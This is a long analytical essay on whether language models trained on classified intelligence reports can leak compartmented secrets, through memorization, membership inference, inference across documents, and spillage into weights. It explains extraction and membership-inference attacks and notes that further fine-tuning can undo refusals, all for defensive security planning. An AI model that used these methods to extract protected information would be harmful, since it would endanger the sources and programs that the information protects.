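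A refusal is also poor evidence that a model hasn't memorized a text. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, report that after further training, three commercial models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some copyrighted books that they had learned earlier and that were not part of the further training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) treats it as well established that fine-tuning can bring out text memorized in earlier training. An agency that relies on refusals to protect C would therefore have to retest them after every later round of training, even one on unclassified text.

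### Fine-tuning on a small collection

Famous novels exist online in many copies, whereas an intelligence report might appear in a training set once. Fine-tuning narrows this difference because the collection is small, training usually passes over it several times, and reports repeat one another. A source's position or the name of a front company may recur in dozens of follow-up reports, even if no two of them share a sentence.

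Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, fine-tuned models on student essays, invented job applications and medical cases, varying one condition at a time. Memorization increased with smaller training sets, longer training and higher learning rates, which make each adjustment to the weights larger. Developers normally stop training when the model's score on held-out text is best, but memorization kept rising until training had lasted about ten times that long. Stopping at the best score prevented much of the memorization, but not all.

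One of their experiments, in which models had to give a number for each job applicant, helps explain why names are vulnerable. When a simple rule connected the number to the applicant's file, the models learned the rule and memorized almost nothing, but when the rule was too hard to learn, they could lower the training penalty only by tying each number to a name. No rule predicts the clerk's name from the rest of the report either, so training pushes the model to store it. Early stopping gives the least protection in such cases because it depends on the average score over all the text, which a few unpredictable words hardly affect.

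In another of their tests, the models were trained on medical cases and then asked for the diagnosis given only the patient's invented identifier. This is closer to Ana's question about the shipment than to a test of copied paragraphs, because a correct answer shows that the model connected a fact with a person.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested how often a fact must appear in fine-tuning data before someone can recover it. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning set between 1 and 50 times each, trained adapters on four small models with three passes over the data, and then supplied the words that came before each address or number. Two of the models reproduced at least half of the items at 10 repetitions, and a third did so at 50. The fourth, VaultGemma, never reached half. Google had pretrained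 it with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can influence the weights and adds random noise.

When Noor and colleagues applied differential privacy during fine-tuning, they recovered nothing from any of the four models, though performance fell by an amount that varied by model. In tests by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, the same method removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Standard differential privacy also protects one training example at a time, so its formal guarantee for a name that appears in fifty reports is weaker than the recovery tests by Noor and colleagues suggest.

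Ten repetitions is not a safe limit. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a similar experiment, which used adapters on two small models and phone numbers hidden in emails. It reports success rates of 33.5 and 44.8 percent for numbers that appeared only once. Whatever explains the gap between the two experiments, an agency would have to measure the threshold on its own model and training procedure.

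#### Adapters and full fine-tuning

Models fine-tuned with adapters tend to memorize less of their training data than models fine-tuned in full, which changes every weight. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found that adapters significantly reduced memorization with little loss in performance. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports a reduction of up to tenfold in memorization of medical records, but the reduction was much larger for Llama 2 7B than for Mistral 7B.

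The evidence on repetition is less consistent. Wang and Li found that duplicated data did not affect adapters the way it affects full fine-tuning, but the items that Noor and colleagues planted became easier to recover when they were repeated more often. It would be unwise to assume that an adapter makes repetition harmless.

The medical-records experiment used federated learning, as the three weapons laboratories do, and full fine-tuning still memorized records at high rates.

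### How many reports an adapter could hold

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied the random-token method to adapters and found that they store 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. According to the paper, a fairly typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits each, it could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

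To compare this with a set of intelligence reports, suppose each report is 1,000 tokens long and the original model needs about 3 bits to encode each token, since it can already predict much of the wording. A report then takes about 3,000 bits. A name that singles out one person among a million takes about 20 bits. Both figures are rough, and a report full of coordinates would need more bits.

| What the adapter would store | Bits needed | Share of an 80-million-bit capacity |
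|---|---|---|
| One name from each of 10,000 reports | 200,000 | 0.25% |
| The full text of 10,000 reports | 30 million | 38% |
| One name from each of 150,000 reports | 3 million | 4% |
| The full text of 150,000 reports | 450 million | 563% |

The adapter has more than enough capacity to hold 10,000 reports word for word. It could not hold 150,000 in full, but it could easily hold a name from each. With full fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter model at 3.6 bits per parameter could hold about 25 billion bits, more than fifty times the full text of the larger collection. Limited capacity therefore doesn't protect names, or the full text of a small collection.

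Capacity sets only an upper limit on what an adapter can reveal. With random tokens, the adapter had nothing to learn except the sequences themselves, and the longest runs lasted 256,000 steps. Ordinary training mostly rewards learning patterns that many documents share. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter on 2,000 examples of three-digit addition, it stored only about 193 bits specific to those examples, although it had room for more than 4 million at 2 bits per parameter. An adapter would probably store more from reports, because they contain far more than sums do that a model can't work out for itself, but the amount can't be determined from the parameter count. Some of what the weights store may also never appear in an answer to any question a user would ask.

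The adapters were still storing more when the measurements ended, so they may be able to hold more than the 10 megabytes. They cannot hold more than the size of the adapter file, which is 80 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

### Why a low average does not protect one name

The strongest reason for confidence is that models never reproduce most of their training text. Cooper and colleagues tested random passages from Books3, the collection that contained the 200 books they studied, and found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6 percent of the passages. An official might reasonably conclude that the risk to any particular report is small.

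But the same model had memorized effectively all of *1984*, which that average doesn't show. The average also gives every passage equal weight, so a paragraph about the weather counts as much as the sentence that names the clerk. If a model trained on 10,000 reports revealed ten of them, the rate would be only 0.1 percent, but the damage would depend on what those ten contained.

Tan and colleagues measured how many bits of individual secrets a model stores, on average. They planted random eight-digit numbers, each worth 26.4 bits, among ordinary training examples and made three passes over the data. The number of bits not stored determines how likely the model is to produce a number when asked the exact question from training. The formula from Hayes and colleagues then gives the attempts needed for an even chance of obtaining it. The last two columns assume the model stored the average number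 of bits.

| Times the number appeared in the training set | Bits stored, out of 26.4 | Chance of producing it in one attempt | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 in 3.9 million | 2.7 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 1 in 181 | 126 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 | 4 |

The official's argument holds up fairly well for a number that appeared once, at least under this training procedure, but it fails by sixteen appearances. A clerk who reports once may be safe, while a productive source whose name or position recurs across a series of reports is exposed. Losing that source would probably also harm the agency most.

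The training method also affects how much a model retains. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only when one of its own attempts was correct. It stored none of the planted secrets, because it almost never guessed one. That result would not apply when analysts correct a model's answers, as in Brandon Stackpole's proposal, because a corrected answer can supply the secret directly.

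An agency knows which names and facts in the training set would do the most damage if revealed, so it can test for those directly instead of relying on an average. Hayes and colleagues show that a single pass through the model is enough to calculate the probability of a given completion. Security staff could run this calculation for every sensitive name and refuse to deploy a model if the highest probability exceeds a set limit.

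A high score would be good evidence of a leak, but a low score would be weaker evidence of safety, because each calculation covers only one wording and one context, and Ana can try others. Even if she recovers no text, the model may still reveal something about its training data. Morris and colleagues found models that reproduced none of their training passages, yet a tester could still tell with high accuracy which passages they had trained on.

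## Learning from a model that a document or program exists

If a user can tell that a particular report was in a model's training set, the user has learned that the report exists, even if the model never repeats a word of it. For most reports this does little harm, since people expect an intelligence agency to write about subjects such as foreign ports. But the government keeps the existence of some programs secret, and letting a user reliably determine whether such a program exists would itself be a breach.

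### When existence is the secret

The US military sorts its special access programs partly by whether officials may admit that they exist. *DoDI 5205.11* (2024), a Department of Defense instruction on managing these programs, defines an acknowledged program as one whose existence may be known but whose details, such as technologies and materials, stay classified. The existence of an unacknowledged program must not be "acknowledged, affirmed, or made known" to anyone who lacks authorization. The Federation of American Scientists gives Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project, as a past example. Waived programs, the most restricted kind, are hidden even from most of the members of Congress who oversee defense.

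Requests for government records raise the same problem. An agency that withholds a record normally searches for it and then cites the legal exemption that allows the refusal, which confirms that the record exists (Office of Government Information Services, 2024). Executive Order 13526 (Information Security Oversight Office copy) therefore lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that records exist when their existence or nonexistence is classified. The Department of Justice calls this a "Glomar denial" in its guidance and allows it only when either answer would reveal exempt information. The name comes from the Glomar Explorer, a submarine retrieval ship linked to Howard Hughes. An Interior Department memo, *September 4, 1998 Memorandum* (1998), traces the courts' recognition of the practice to a 1976 case about the CIA's ties to that ship.

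A refusal of this kind keeps the secret only if the agency gives it whether or not records exist. Agencies ordinarily give it without searching first. PPSA (2025), a privacy group that sued several agencies, argues in a Supreme Court filing that the text of the Freedom of Information Act gives no basis for skipping the search. Whether or not the law allows it, skipping the search helps keep the secret, because an official who hasn't looked can't reveal what a search would have found.

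A trained model has no such advantage, since the records have already shaped its weights. Suppose compartment C protects an unacknowledged program. If the model declines to discuss the program's real code name but says it doesn't recognize invented ones, Ana can infer from the refusal that the program exists. The combined label discussed earlier has a similar flaw, because anyone who sees a model marked Top Secret with compartments A, B and C learns that C exists.

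### The membership game

Membership inference means working out from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data. Researchers describe it as a game between a challenger and a guesser.

1. The challenger picks a document and flips a coin.
2. On heads, the challenger trains a model on a collection that includes the document. On tails, the challenger leaves the document out.
3. The guesser receives the document and access to the model, and must answer "in" or "out".

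Most tests give each document a score and label it "in" the training data when the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of training documents labeled "in". The false-positive rate is the share of other documents labeled "in". Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Papers often summarize a test by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. AUC equals the chance that a random training document scores higher than a random document from outside the training set, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. But AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that produce too many false positives to be useful. Someone who wants to act on a single result needs to know how many training documents the test finds when false positives are rare.

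*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) shows that an attack can have a respectable AUC but a low true-positive rate when few false positives are allowed. One of its best results is an AUC of about 0.72, with a true-positive rate of only about 5.3 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

Suppose someone applies this test to 10,000 documents, half of them from the training set. It flags 265 of the 5,000 training documents and 50 of the others. A flag is right about 84 percent of the time, but the test misses 4,735 training documents. If only 100 of the 10,000 came from the training set, the test would flag about 5 documents correctly and 99 wrongly, so a flag would be right about 5 percent of the time. An outsider searching for secret programs is probably closer to this second case.

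### How well the tests work

Early results on pretrained models were reassuring. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran existing tests for whether a document was in the training data on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In most settings, the tests barely beat guessing. One explanation was that each model had made few passes over a very large training set. Another was that a new document may share many phrases with documents in the training set, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

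Some other papers had reported AUCs of about 0.8. Many compared documents from before a model's training cutoff with documents from after it, so a test could score well just by recognizing newer text. An agency that checked its own model by comparing last year's reports with this year's would make the same mistake.

Duan and colleagues ran fairly weak tests, which left open whether stronger ones would do better. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Their method needs many reference models similar to the target model, each trained on a random half of a large pool of documents, so that about half of them are trained on any given document. The tester records how well each reference model predicts the document,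 which gives one range of results for models trained on it and another for models that weren't. The tester then compares the target model's result with both ranges.

This stronger test clearly beat guessing, but not by much. When the models made one pass over a training set of the usual size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. The larger models also had more training data, so this doesn't show that large models are safer. With the amount of data fixed, larger models revealed more.

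Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 documents that their test most confidently classified as training data for a model with 140 million parameters. Of these, 713 were in the training set. Random picks would have been right about 500 times, since half of the documents tested were in the training set.

They then tried to extract the 713 and could not recover any with a meaningful probability. Extracting the most exposed one with a 90 percent chance of success would have taken more than 230,000 attempts. As in the experiments by Morris and colleagues, membership could be detected even when extraction failed, so an agency with an unacknowledged program would have to test for both.

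#### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning usually gives a stronger signal. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the small training sets and repeated passes that also increase memorization. Experiments by Hayes and colleagues support the point about repetition, although they used pretraining. Two passes over half of the data gave an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one pass over all of it. In another experiment, AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. But the extra passes did not improve detection at very low false-positive rates, and sometimes made it worse, so they did not produce more detections that a tester could be confident about.

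Simple tests have trouble distinguishing text a model has seen from text that is easy to predict. A model may predict a routine weather summary well because it is routine, and a C report badly because it is full of unusual names, regardless of which it has seen. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how much better the model could still get at predicting a text. After enough training, the model has little room to improve on documents from its training set and more room to improve on new ones. The method imitates further training by placing chosen text in the model's input, so the tester doesn't have to train anything. This removes the largest expense of the reference-model method, so cost can't be relied on to prevent strong tests.

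### One document, a collection or a topic

Membership tests are much more powerful on a whole collection of documents than on a single one. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri et al., 2024) argues that they work on language models only when the tester can combine multiple documents. Each document gives a faint signal, and averaging the scores partly cancels the random errors.

Weak evidence from single documents can add up quickly across a collection. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution, documents are independent, and a test on one document has an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. The average scores of training documents and other documents then differ by about 0.18 standard deviations. Averaging n scores multiplies that gap by √n relative to the noise. With 100 documents, the test can distinguish a collection that was in the training set from one that wasn't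 with an AUC of about 0.90. With 500, the AUC is above 0.99. Real reports from one program resemble each other, so the gain would be smaller, but a low AUC on single documents doesn't mean a large collection is protected.

Ana is most likely to ask whether a program exists, and neither kind of test addresses that question. She may have only an overheard code name, and if the model can explain what it refers to, she doesn't need to know which report it came from. Membership scores don't measure this kind of knowledge about a topic. A model could do well on every test of an individual document and still have learned the name from hundreds of reports that each contributed a little.

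### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, the limit on each training example's influence, is the main formal defense against membership inference. A training procedure M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one example can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection, and when both are 0 the example has no effect.

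The definition translates directly into the membership game. Let S be all the models for which the guesser would say "in". The probability of landing in S is the true-positive rate when the example was in the training set, and the false-positive rate when it wasn't. So

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

This limit holds for any guesser, including one who has the weights, unlimited computing power and every other document in the training set. It also covers methods that nobody has invented yet, whereas tests like those of Hayes and colleagues can show only that known methods fail. But it limits only what the model reveals because of that one example.

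Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters, this way on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models. Google's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, a guesser who accepts a false-positive rate of 1 percent can detect at most about 7.4 percent of the training sequences.

VaultGemma's developers acknowledge that the protection reduces quality. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured what share of the factual claims in each model's answers were correct.

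| Subject of the questions | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

VaultGemma did about as well on science as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Gemma 3 is a newer series than the one VaultGemma is based on, so privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3. All three models are far smaller than the commercial ones the Pentagon uses, and privacy could affect performance differently at that scale.

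VaultGemma's developers warn that applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning can create a false sense of security, because it leaves the pretraining data exposed. This matters less to an agency that starts with a commercial model and adds secrets only in later training stages. Each of those stages would still need differential privacy, including any in which analysts correct the model's answers.

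#### When one secret appears in many documents

The guarantee covers a single sequence, but a program's code name may appear in hundreds. Each sequence removed from the training set can multiply the probabilities by another factor of e^ε, so for k sequences ε grows to kε. VaultGemma's parameters give the following limits.

| Sequences that contain the secret | Combined ε | Most a guesser could detect at a 1 percent false-positive rate |
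|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 55% |
| 3 | 6 | More than 99% |

The allowance δ also grows, to δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). By 13 sequences it exceeds 1, and the guarantee no longer rules anything out. Even a single 5,000-token report fills about five sequences, so its protection is much weaker than the stated parameters suggest.

These are upper limits, and the actual leak may be far smaller, as the recovery tests by Noor and colleagues suggest. But an agency that wants a guarantee can't rely on an attack having failed. To keep the combined ε at 2 for a name that appears in 50 reports of one sequence each, it would need an ε of 0.04 for each report, which means much more noise or training data.

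The agency could instead protect the whole program as one unit, so that the definition compares training on all of the program's documents with training on none of them. This would give the right guarantee for an unacknowledged program, but it would also defeat the purpose of including the documents, because the model would have to behave almost as if it had never been trained on them. Even Dia, who is allowed to know about C, would learn almost nothing about it from the model.

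### Whether an insider could use any of this

Membership inference arguably assumes an unlikely attacker. The guesser in the game starts with the document, and if Ana already had the C report, she would know that it exists. She also sees only text in a chat window, while many tests need the probabilities that the model assigned to each token. She can't train 128 reference models at her desk. Guessing at the document's wording wouldn't help either, because existing tests are very sensitive to small changes in the text, as Duan and colleagues found.

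This objection seems right to me in substance for an ordinary analyst asking about a single report, and the evidence on low true-positive rates makes it stronger. It is weaker for people with other kinds of access. Engineers who maintain the model can use the weights to calculate the probability it assigns to any text. In the three laboratories' federated project, staff at one site who had candidate text could test whether the shared weights had been trained on it at another site. A test might also help someone who holds a page of doubtful origin, because evidence that the page was in the training set would suggest that it is genuine.

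The objection doesn't apply to questions about a topic, because Ana can type in a code name and read the answer without having a document or seeing any probabilities. Before giving her an account, security staff could ask the model about the name of every unacknowledged program and about invented names, then check whether anyone can tell the two sets of answers apart. Whoever ran this check would need to be admitted to all of those programs, and they could never try every wording of a question.

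Leaving an unacknowledged program's documents out of any shared training set is simpler and safer. As far as those documents are concerned, the model is then like the official who never searched the files. It could still infer that the program exists from details about budgets, travel or test sites in other reports.

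## Secrets a model can infer without having read them

A model may work out a secret from its training documents even after an agency has removed every document that states it. Unlike memorization, inference draws a conclusion that no training document states, and it may require only one report and some public knowledge. Aggregation combines items into a conclusion more sensitive than any one of them.

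Suppose the agency has left out the C report that names the clerk who photographed the missile parts. A report in A mentions that the source took the photographs on a night shift, and lists the nine port employees who worked it. A report in B mentions that the source handed them over at a trade fair, and lists the 30 port employees who attended. The clerk is on both lists. If the port has 600 employees and working that shift is unrelated to attending the fair, the expected number of other people on both lists is 8 × 29/599, or about 0.4. About two times in three, the clerk is the only person on both lists, so anyone who compares them can identify the source.

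### When a combination becomes classified

Obama's order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that no item reveals on its own. A federal regulation, *§ 1203.302*, restates the rule and defines a compilation as an aggregate of existing unclassified items. A training set of public documents fits that definition well, so an official could in principle classify the whole set even though anyone may read each document in it.

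The clause doesn't directly cover the clerk's case, because the reports in A and B are already Top Secret. It also only permits classification, so it doesn't protect the conclusion until an official notices the combination and decides to classify it.

One alternative is to classify the items that give the secret away, instead of the compilation. Engineers assembling a training set could then leave those items out. But someone would have to know in advance which items reveal the secret together, and 10,000 reports form about 50 million pairs to check.

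Nuclear weapons information is classified under a different rule. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes all atomic-energy information in the Manhattan Project as "born classified", meaning it was secret from the moment it existed, without any official's decision. Congress continued these controls in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which calls the protected information Restricted Data.

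The government relied on this doctrine in 1979, when it tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) recounts that a journalist had put the design together from unclassified materials. According to a column in the New York Law Journal, the government argued that the information would remain Restricted Data even if it was partly the journalist's own original work. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on the argument.

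If the government's argument is right, a weapon design that a model worked out from physics textbooks would be classified as soon as it appeared on the screen, even if nobody present recognized it. A model's conclusion about a port clerk would not be classified until an official decided to classify it.

### Inference in databases

Database designers faced this problem decades before language models. Suppose Ana has permission to look up the total fuel delivered to a base and the amount delivered to each unit she knows about. If the total is 900 tons and those units account for 800, she can conclude that 100 tons went to something hidden from her. The National Computer Security Center's *Inference and Aggregation Issues in Secure Database Management Systems* is the first of five volumes on such problems.

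An error message can also reveal a secret. Suppose a record in C shows that a ship on voyage 114 is carrying missile parts. Ana can't see that record, so she tries to enter one for the same voyage. If the database rejects her entry because voyage 114 already has a record, she learns that a hidden one exists. Polyinstantiation avoids this by storing different versions of a record for different labels.

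| Voyage | Cargo | Label of this version | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | Machine tools | Top Secret, no compartment | Ana, Ben, Cho and Dia |
| 114 | Missile parts | Top Secret, C | Cho and Dia |

*Polyinstantiation for Cover Stories* (Sandhu and Jajodia) deliberately uses the technique to give users with lower labels a false but plausible version. Critics objected that this amounts to lying. Sandhu and Jajodia replied in *Restricted Polyinstantiation or How to Close Signaling Channels Without Duplicity* (1990) that a disciplined designer can store several versions and stay truthful. For example, the lower version could show the cargo as "restricted", but Ana would then know that something was hidden. Cho, who is allowed to read both versions, needs some way of telling which is true. *Comparative study of polyinstantiation models in MLS database* (Sallam, Elrabie and Faragallah,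 2010) lists such ambiguity among the main problems of these systems.

A model's weights don't store records in separate rows that a system can choose between. If developers trained a model on both versions and Ana asked about voyage 114, the model might name either cargo. It might also mention the conflict, which would expose the cover story.

### Experiments on scattered evidence

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) appears to be the first demonstration that a fine-tuned model can state a fact that its training examples only imply. The researchers gave five well-known cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between these and other cities. A city 16,900 kilometers from Sydney could lie anywhere on a circle around Sydney, so it takes several distances to single out Paris. To rule out easy clues, the researchers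 used only other cities at least 2,000 kilometers from the renamed one.

After one pass over 25,225 examples, about 5,000 for each hidden city, the models named the right city 56 percent of the time. They did this without writing out any reasoning or having any of the distances in the input. They also gave the right local food an average probability of 57 percent when the wrong options came from neighboring countries.

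In another of the five tasks, the researchers trained models on individual flips of biased coins, so each example held little evidence of a coin's bias. Telling a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that does so 80 percent of the time takes at least 122 flips at 90 percent confidence. For 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4, the researchers could tell which coin a model had been trained on from the probability it gave to the 80 percent answer. Differential privacy for single documents would not rule out this kind of learning, because the conclusion doesn't depend on any one document.

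Models that had seen only inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions could write out most of the simple ones, but they struggled with more complex ones and were poor at combining two. In a harder task, where the examples mixed two functions without naming either, the models identified the pair more often than chance but were still often wrong. Treutlein and colleagues doubted that models of the time could make such inferences in settings that matter for safety, where the reasoning would be much more complex. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

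#### Joining two reports

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found that combining just two facts, as the clerk's case requires, can be harder for a model than locating a city from thousands of distances. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts in separate documents, such as who Russ is married to and where that person was born. The models could recall each fact, but when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance.

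This is weak protection for the clerk. The same models could usually join the facts when they reasoned in writing first, as reasoning models such as those at Los Alamos routinely do. Models could also sometimes join the facts without written reasoning if one of them came from pretraining, and Llama 3 8B answered about 20 percent of the questions correctly in that case. An agency that fine-tunes a commercial model on classified reports creates this mixture of pretrained and fine-tuned facts, so a single report in A could be enough for the model to infer a secret if the other half is public.

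Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small models from scratch to find out why a model can fail to combine two facts it knows. The models failed when the second fact had appeared in training only by itself, never as a step in a longer chain. Their later layers had learned to output the fact but not to reason with it. Passing the data through the same layers twice greatly improved the results, so a different design may remove the limitation.

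#### Evidence since 2024

Later experiments with GPT-4o also had mixed results. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained it on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots and then showed it sample answers without the chatbots' names. The model could identify the chatbot that always replied in German, but not the one that gave wrong yes-or-no answers or the one that favored words beginning with vowels. An analyst who describes some odd activity and asks which program could explain it would be giving the model a similar task.

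*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes 20 models that researchers fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word. The word appears nowhere in the training conversations, so a model has to infer it to produce good hints. A model trained on an agency's reports could similarly infer a code name that the agency had deleted from every report.

A model can also infer a rule that nobody wrote down. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarizes experiments in which models trained on choices that followed an unstated pattern, such as always taking the risky option, could sometimes describe the pattern. A list of which ships a navy stopped and which it let pass might reveal its policy in the same way.

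An agency can't use these experiments to estimate how often its own model would infer a secret. The researchers made the training sets for their tests, whereas real reports are more varied and contain much irrelevant material, which could make inference harder. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Balesni and colleagues saw signs that larger models are better at combining facts without written reasoning, so failures by the tested models are poor evidence that a current one would fail.

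### Whether Ben may have the conclusion

Ben belongs to A and B, so he may read both lists of port employees and compare them himself. The labels would also let a system compare them for him, because the lowest label that dominates both reports is Top Secret with A and B, which is Ben's own label. But that calculation uses only the labels of the sources, and the answer is a name that the government protects in C, which Ben can't access.

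If a classification guide already puts the identities of sources in C, the clerk's name belongs there however Ben or the model arrived at it, and the system should withhold the answer from him. If no guide covers the conclusion, only an official with original classification authority, which few people have, can decide whether to classify it. *Executive Order 12958*, the forerunner of the current order, restricted that authority to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other designated officials, and required them to delegate it as little as possible. Under the current order, which Obama issued, Ben would have to protect a conclusion that he thought should be classified and send it to the agency, which would have 30 days to decide.

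That procedure suits an analyst who makes such a discovery a few times in a career. It is too slow for a model that produces a new conclusion in seconds, so officials would have to decide in advance how to treat whole kinds of conclusion. They would also have to ensure that a refusal doesn't confirm the clerk's name, just as it mustn't confirm a secret program's code name. It would sometimes be more sensible to admit him to C.

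Ana's case is simpler. She is not allowed to read the list in B, so she should not receive a name that depends on it. A model trained on both reports could still give her that name.

### Whether inference defeats compartmentation

The blog post from Canisius argues that the Pentagon cannot guarantee that a model trained at one classification level won't infer something that belongs at a higher one. Its example is a model trained on reports of troop movements, sensor readings from the same area, and technical documents about the sensor. Older inference software used a limited set of rules that people wrote and could check, but nobody can list everything a language model might conclude.

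The post is right that there is no guarantee, but there was never one for people either. It concedes that someone who thoroughly understood all three collections could draw the same conclusions. Compartmentation keeps the number of people like Dia small, so that most analysts never hold enough pieces to combine, but it doesn't prevent those few from making the inference.

A model that relies on retrieval can preserve that limit. If its weights contain nothing classified and the software fetches only what Ana may read, any secret it infers for her comes from public knowledge and documents she could have combined herself. An experiment in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) supports controlling the input. Models playing a fictional character often used facts that the character could not know. Asking them to first list what the character could perceive was unreliable,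 because the lists often included things the character had not heard. When the input contained only the character's view of events, the use of forbidden facts fell from 60.7 percentage points to zero.

Retrieval still makes inference faster. Ana might need a year to notice a pattern across 10,000 reports in A, while a model could find it in an afternoon. An agency may therefore have to divide A more finely, or limit how much of it one person can search at once.

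The claim that inference defeats compartmentation is much stronger for a shared model trained on A, B and C. That model can combine reports that no rule would let Ana combine and give her the result. Security staff can't find such a leak by comparing the model's answers with the training documents, because no document contains the conclusion. They would have to list the conclusions that would do the most damage and try to obtain each one from an account with Ana's access, starting with the name of the person who took the photographs.

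## Spillage into weights, and whether it can be cleaned up

If a test from Ana's account produces the clerk's name, the agency has a security incident and must find out how the name reached her. It would turn first to the rules on spillage. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security rules for federal systems that hold classified information, defines spillage as an incident that puts such information on a computer system not authorized to store or process it. The 2022 wording, reproduced under *contamination* in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but falls below the Confidential level.

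A spill can occur even if nobody reads the information or handles it carelessly. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog of security measures, explains that people may send information they believe to be at one classification level and learn later that it belongs at a higher one. If officials upgrade a report from Secret to Top Secret after a model has trained on it, the model may become a spill even though the training broke no rule at the time.

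### Which events count

The definition compares information with the system that holds it. That works well for disks and networks, but less well for a model's answers.

| Event | Spillage? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A misfiled C report enters the training set on a system approved only for A | Yes | The file is a spill even before training begins |
| An engineer copies a model trained on Top Secret reports to a Secret network | Yes, if the weights hold Top Secret information | Officials may disagree about what the weights hold |
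| A shared model sends Ana a C fact, and her workstation is approved only for A | Yes | The workstation has no authorization for C |
| Ana reads the same answer on a terminal approved for A, B and C | Disputed | Ana lacks authorization, but every machine has it |
| A model gives Ana a confident, false answer that resembles a secret | Disputed | Perhaps nothing classified has moved |

Moving information between compartments at the same level can also be spillage. A 2015 definition in NIST's *spillage* entry includes a transfer to a system with a "different security category". But neither version of the definition mentions people, so Ana's answer on the approved terminal is an unauthorized disclosure that arguably isn't spillage. Using the word for both would be sensible, because the clerk is in the same danger and the agency has much the same work to do.

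A false answer is harder to handle. Suppose the model tells Ana that a different employee took the photographs. The answer reveals no secret about that employee, but it may still include the correct port and the night shift. Only someone admitted to C can check. The agency's reaction may itself confirm what Ana read, as a refusal to discuss a secret program can. CNSS's *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008) requires investigators to ask whether further inquiry would increase the damage. It would be safer for the agency to respond to true and false answers in ways that look the same to Ana.

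### The response steps, applied to weights

The national policy and the instruction that implements it are old, but a June 2026 checklist in STIG Viewer's *Security Incident/Spillage* (2026) still cites both. NIST's control on spillage, IR-9, gives the response in its most compact form:

1. Make someone responsible for the response.
2. Identify the information involved.
3. Alert the right people through a channel not associated with the spill.
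4. Isolate the contaminated system.
5. Eradicate the information from it.
6. Identify other systems that the information may have reached.

Agencies can add their own steps. Optional parts of the control cover how to keep staff working during the cleanup and how to deal with people who saw the information.

A misfiled report is easy to identify once someone notices it, but finding out what information from it ended up in the weights requires the kinds of extraction test described earlier. CNSS lists 15 questions for the formal inquiry, including where the information is now stored. An investigator can answer that with a file name if the information is on a disk, but in a model, any of the billions of weights may hold part of it.

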